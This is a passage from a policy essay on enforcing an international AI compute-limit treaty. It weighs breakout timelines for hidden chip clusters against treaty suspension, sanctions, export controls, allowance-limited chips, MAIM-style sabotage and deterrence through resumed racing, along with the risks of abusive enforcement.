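*Breakout* is a fast move from apparent compliance to a forbidden capability, completed before others can respond. Suppose a state hides 1,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's maximum. Together they do 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, so they reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in the draft by Scher and colleagues, in about 29 days. The table gives the same calculation for other clusters and a higher limit.

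| Hidden chips | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 289 days | 79 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 289 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |

To prevent the breach, other states have to detect it, decide what to do and stop it within that time. Under the draft treaty's short deadlines, an accused government has five days to explain itself and must open a suspected site within 24 hours of the Council's order. If the Council takes two days to agree and the inspectors three to reach a conclusion, the whole procedure lasts 11 days. If inspectors noticed the 1,000 chips after a week, governments would have another 11 days to act once the procedure ended. If they noticed later than about day 18, the run would finish before the procedure did. With 10,000 chips, it would finish before the accused government had to reply.

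Dozens of existing models already exceed the limit, so crossing it would not be a disaster in itself. The limit is set low to give early warning. At present, a cluster of 1,000 chips that crossed it would need roughly eight more years to reach 10²⁶ operations, so other governments would have time to respond as long as algorithms did not improve much. But they would have to make sacrifices to act against a breach that had not yet harmed anyone, which they failed to do with North Korea.

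### Suspending the deal or imposing sanctions

The simplest response to a breach is to stop complying too. Treaty law allows a state to suspend an agreement when the other side seriously violates it. A government can do this alone, in a day, without a Security Council vote.

Governments do not always act this quickly. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a missile that the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles forbade. The United States did not suspend the treaty until February 2019, and it withdrew that August. For most of that time, it hoped to bring Russia back into compliance and did not want to lose the treaty. A government that feared an AI race would have the same reason to hesitate, since suspending an AI agreement would restart the race.

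States can impose economic sanctions without giving up the agreement, but sanctions are slow and often fail. *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) counts about a third of its cases as at least partly successful, and other scholars think this figure is too high. In 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves, but this did not end the war in Ukraine.

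Sanctions work best when one country depends on another much more than the reverse, which is not the case with the United States and China. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* points out that the American chip companies Intel, Broadcom, Qualcomm and Marvell have earned more in China than at home. China can also restrict exports that American factories need.

Pressure can also come from markets. The Financial Action Task Force isn't based on a treaty, but banks treat countries on its "grey list" as risky. This makes loans and payments more expensive there, so governments work hard to get off the list. A similar list of countries with undeclared data centres might affect where companies invest. It would have much less effect on the United States or China, which have never been on the grey list and whose markets banks and investors can't easily avoid.

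### Chip export controls

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Chinese companies have found ways around the restrictions, including renting American chips in other countries. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused the Chinese developer Moonshot of acquiring servers with banned Nvidia chips and using others in Thailand (*Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive disputed the accusation (Stan, *White House*, 2026).

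According to BIS (2026), the American export control agency, a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 should stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use its advanced chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that were already doing this have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one. Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need licences too, unless the customer is American.

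The rule's threshold, measured in units of chip performance, equals about 757 H100 chips. A Chinese company just below the threshold could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 38 days, but would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶. The rule is therefore designed to hold back frontier developers, and would do little to enforce a limit as low as the one in the draft treaty. Data centres that share work over a network count as one site, but a developer might spread its work across unconnected ones.

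Early reports suggest that American measures can slow Chinese developers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed people who said that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Z.AI, another leading Chinese developer, did not release its next flagship model in November as planned. One person attributed this partly to American companies' better defences against distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The same person said that the new rule could delay the launch until 2027.

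The rule was only a week old at the time, so these are mostly predictions, and Chinese companies have a reason to exaggerate the harm if they hope to get the rule changed. Z.AI also released a smaller model that week, which it says matches the performance of models three to four times its size. Chip controls encourage this kind of efficiency, which would weaken a treaty based on training compute.

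The present chip controls cut China off however it behaves. That is a flaw in a tool for enforcing an AI treaty, and Belfield wanted to fix it. Washington has also treated access to chips as something to sell. In 2025, it agreed to let Nvidia export a weaker AI chip to China in return for 15% of the revenue. The controls would enforce a treaty only if the United States promised to relax them while China complied, and China believed the promise. Even then, they could not restrain the United States itself.

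Chips could also enforce the rules themselves. Ansari describes a design in which each chip has an allowance of operations that shrinks as the chip runs, and the chip stops when the allowance runs out. The circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100. If each of the 1,000 hidden chips had a week's allowance, together they would stop at about a quarter of 10²⁴ FLOP, without anyone detecting or deciding anything. But such chips are years away, and someone would have to renew the allowances. China would be unlikely to buy chips that the US government could switch off. If both governments had to approve each renewal, either could shut down the other's data centres in a dispute.

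### Threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a harsher form of enforcement that they call "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. If one state tried to dominate the others through advanced AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They would start with covert cyberattacks on its training runs and, if those failed, could go as far as bombing its data centres. Expecting this, no state would try. Hendrycks and his colleagues think this situation already exists, because data centres are vulnerable and no great power would wait to be dominated. They want governments to make it more stable by explaining in advance how they would escalate and by building data centres far from cities.

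MAIM's clear advantage over the other tools is that it could reach the United States and China without a vote or a treaty. But the comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an unmistakable attack. Under MAIM, a state has to attack first, based on intelligence about what a rival's software may soon be able to do. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold warns that governments could miss a real breakthrough or see one that was not there. David Abecassis, who also worked on MIRI's draft treaty, argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that deterrence needs a clearer line, which a state would cross early enough for others to respond.

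Sabotage may also achieve little. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Iran soon replaced them. An AI developer can keep copies of a partly trained model in several places, so bombing a data centre would destroy the chips but perhaps not the model. The United States has far more computing power than China, spread over many sites, and could recover more easily, so the threat of sabotage would restrain the leading country least.

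The total risk of war grows each time a government carries out a threat to attack a rival's data centres. If one attack on a nuclear-armed rival had a 5% chance of starting a major war, ten attacks over the life of a treaty would have about a 40% chance. Governments would probably give up or change course before the tenth attack, but a rival that expected this would fear the threat less.

### Which tools could bind the United States or China?

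| Tool | Fast enough for a 29-day breach? | Effect on the United States or China | Effect on other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspending the agreement | Yes, if the government is willing | Strong while the rivals are close | Little |
| Sanctions | No | Weak, since both can hit back | Moderate |
| Chip export controls | No, if the chips have already arrived | Slow China, cannot restrain the United States | Strong |
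| Chips with allowances | Yes | Strong, but only if both accept them | Strong |
| Sabotage | Perhaps | Uncertain, with a risk of nuclear war | Stronger, but still a risk of war |

Most of these tools would work far better against other countries than against the United States or China. If those two agreed, they could deny a smaller state chips, trade and access to finance, and the Security Council might support them. This would be useful, even if it seems unfair. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China halted without enforcement elsewhere, developers in other countries would catch up in a couple of years. But the tools would have little effect on the United States and China themselves, the two countries most likely to build dangerous AI soon. Their only strong and immediate way to restrain each other is to threaten to suspend the agreement.

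### An agreement without a policeman

An agreement between rivals does not need a higher authority to enforce it if each can detect a breach early and respond by resuming what it had given up. The fear of losing the other's restraint then deters each from cheating. This largely satisfies the theory of Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, which requires only that a state lose more than it gains by cheating, because the injured state can impose that loss itself.

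Suppose a country gains 5 points for every month it cheats in secret. Once its rival finds out, the two race again, and each month of the race leaves the country 2 points worse off than if both had kept the agreement. If its leaders care about the first 24 months of the race, they expect to lose 48 points, so cheating benefits the country only if it stays secret for more than about nine and a half months. If they care about only the first six months, the expected loss is 12 points, and two and a half months of secrecy are enough.

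The threat that a rival will resume work can deter a country from cheating if inspectors catch each breach before the gains from cheating exceed the losses, even if that takes longer than a few days. But this works only if the rival can catch up. If four months of secret work gave one country a permanent lead, for example because its AI had begun to improve itself much faster than people could improve it, the rival would resume too late to punish it.

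Each country must also prefer mutual restraint to a race. Boris Babic and Brian Wong, in Fortune (2026), compare AI competition to a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag together or a rabbit each alone. Neither gains by leaving the hunt while the other stays, so each mainly needs to know that the other will stay. According to an essay in Lawfare, rivals have more reason to agree on a truce the closer their race is. If these writers are right, enforcement is a smaller problem than verification. But if either government values a secret lead more than a safe world, the competition is closer to a prisoner's dilemma, and the threat to resume the race has to be strong.

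The 1987 missile treaty partly supports the hopeful view. The United States and the Soviet Union carried out its cuts and inspected each other's sites without a court or police force to appeal to. The treaty lasted more than 30 years, but by the end Russia had apparently decided that the forbidden missile was worth more than the treaty, and the American threat to respond in kind did not change its mind.

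If both countries in an AI treaty keep their chips in monitored data centres, either can quickly resume AI development, whether to answer a breach or to break out of the treaty itself. Scher and colleagues note that dismantling the chips and the factories that make them could lengthen the time needed to break out to a decade or more. However, it would also leave an honest country unable to respond for years if its rival had hidden some chips. Keeping the chips is probably safer while the two governments distrust each other's declarations, even though it makes fast detection more important.

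When two rivals enforce a deal by threatening to resume AI training, other countries share the risk. If China cheated and the United States resumed training, people in countries that had kept every rule would face the risks of the race again.

### When enforcement goes wrong

A body strong enough to stop a great power could also make terrible mistakes. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq, saying that Iraq had kept banned weapons in defiance of the Security Council. UN inspectors had returned to the country only months before and wanted more time. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had no stockpiles of such weapons. Hundreds of thousands of people died in the war and the violence that followed.

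In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspectors to eavesdrop on Iraq's government. The reports lent support to Iraq's long-standing accusation that the inspectors were spying. Attacks can also strengthen the programme they are meant to stop. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) found that after Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein put far more money and people into a secret weapons effort.

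The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues addresses this danger but does not solve it. It would let any member use "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks and military strikes, to stop the development of superintelligence. A government would normally have to try sanctions first. It would also have to explain publicly what it was attacking and what would end the attack, and it could not seize territory or overthrow another government. The Executive Council would review each action afterwards.

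Two clauses weaken these safeguards. Since the Council acts by consensus, it could not condemn an American or Chinese attack without the attacker's consent. Under the draft, any unauthorised training above the limits is also assumed to be an attempt to build superintelligence, so a company that used more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train a weather model could give a hostile government a legal excuse to bomb its data centre. Scher and colleagues reply that states already attack programmes they fear, as in Iran, and that written conditions would at least restrict such attacks. This is partly convincing, but members are also asked not to retaliate against an attack that meets the conditions, which could make a government more willing to start one.

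Governments could also misuse the treaty at home. To enforce its ban on some AI research, members would monitor where certain researchers work, interview them, and punish those who broke the rules. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff. A government that wanted to silence one of these people could accuse them of forbidden research, and secrecy rules might prevent outsiders from checking the charge. The draft's defence is that superintelligence in the hands of a few people would threaten freedom far more. People who accept this could still ask for independent courts and a public count of investigations.

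The WTO's old system is a more modest model of enforcement because it limited retaliation to the harm done. An AI treaty could let experts from third countries publish findings on suspected breaches within a few days, without giving them power to order anything. If they found that one country had exceeded the training limit by 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the other could exceed it by up to the same amount while both returned to compliance. This would not stop a country that had decided to race, but it would let governments respond quickly to smaller breaches without ending the treaty or using military force.
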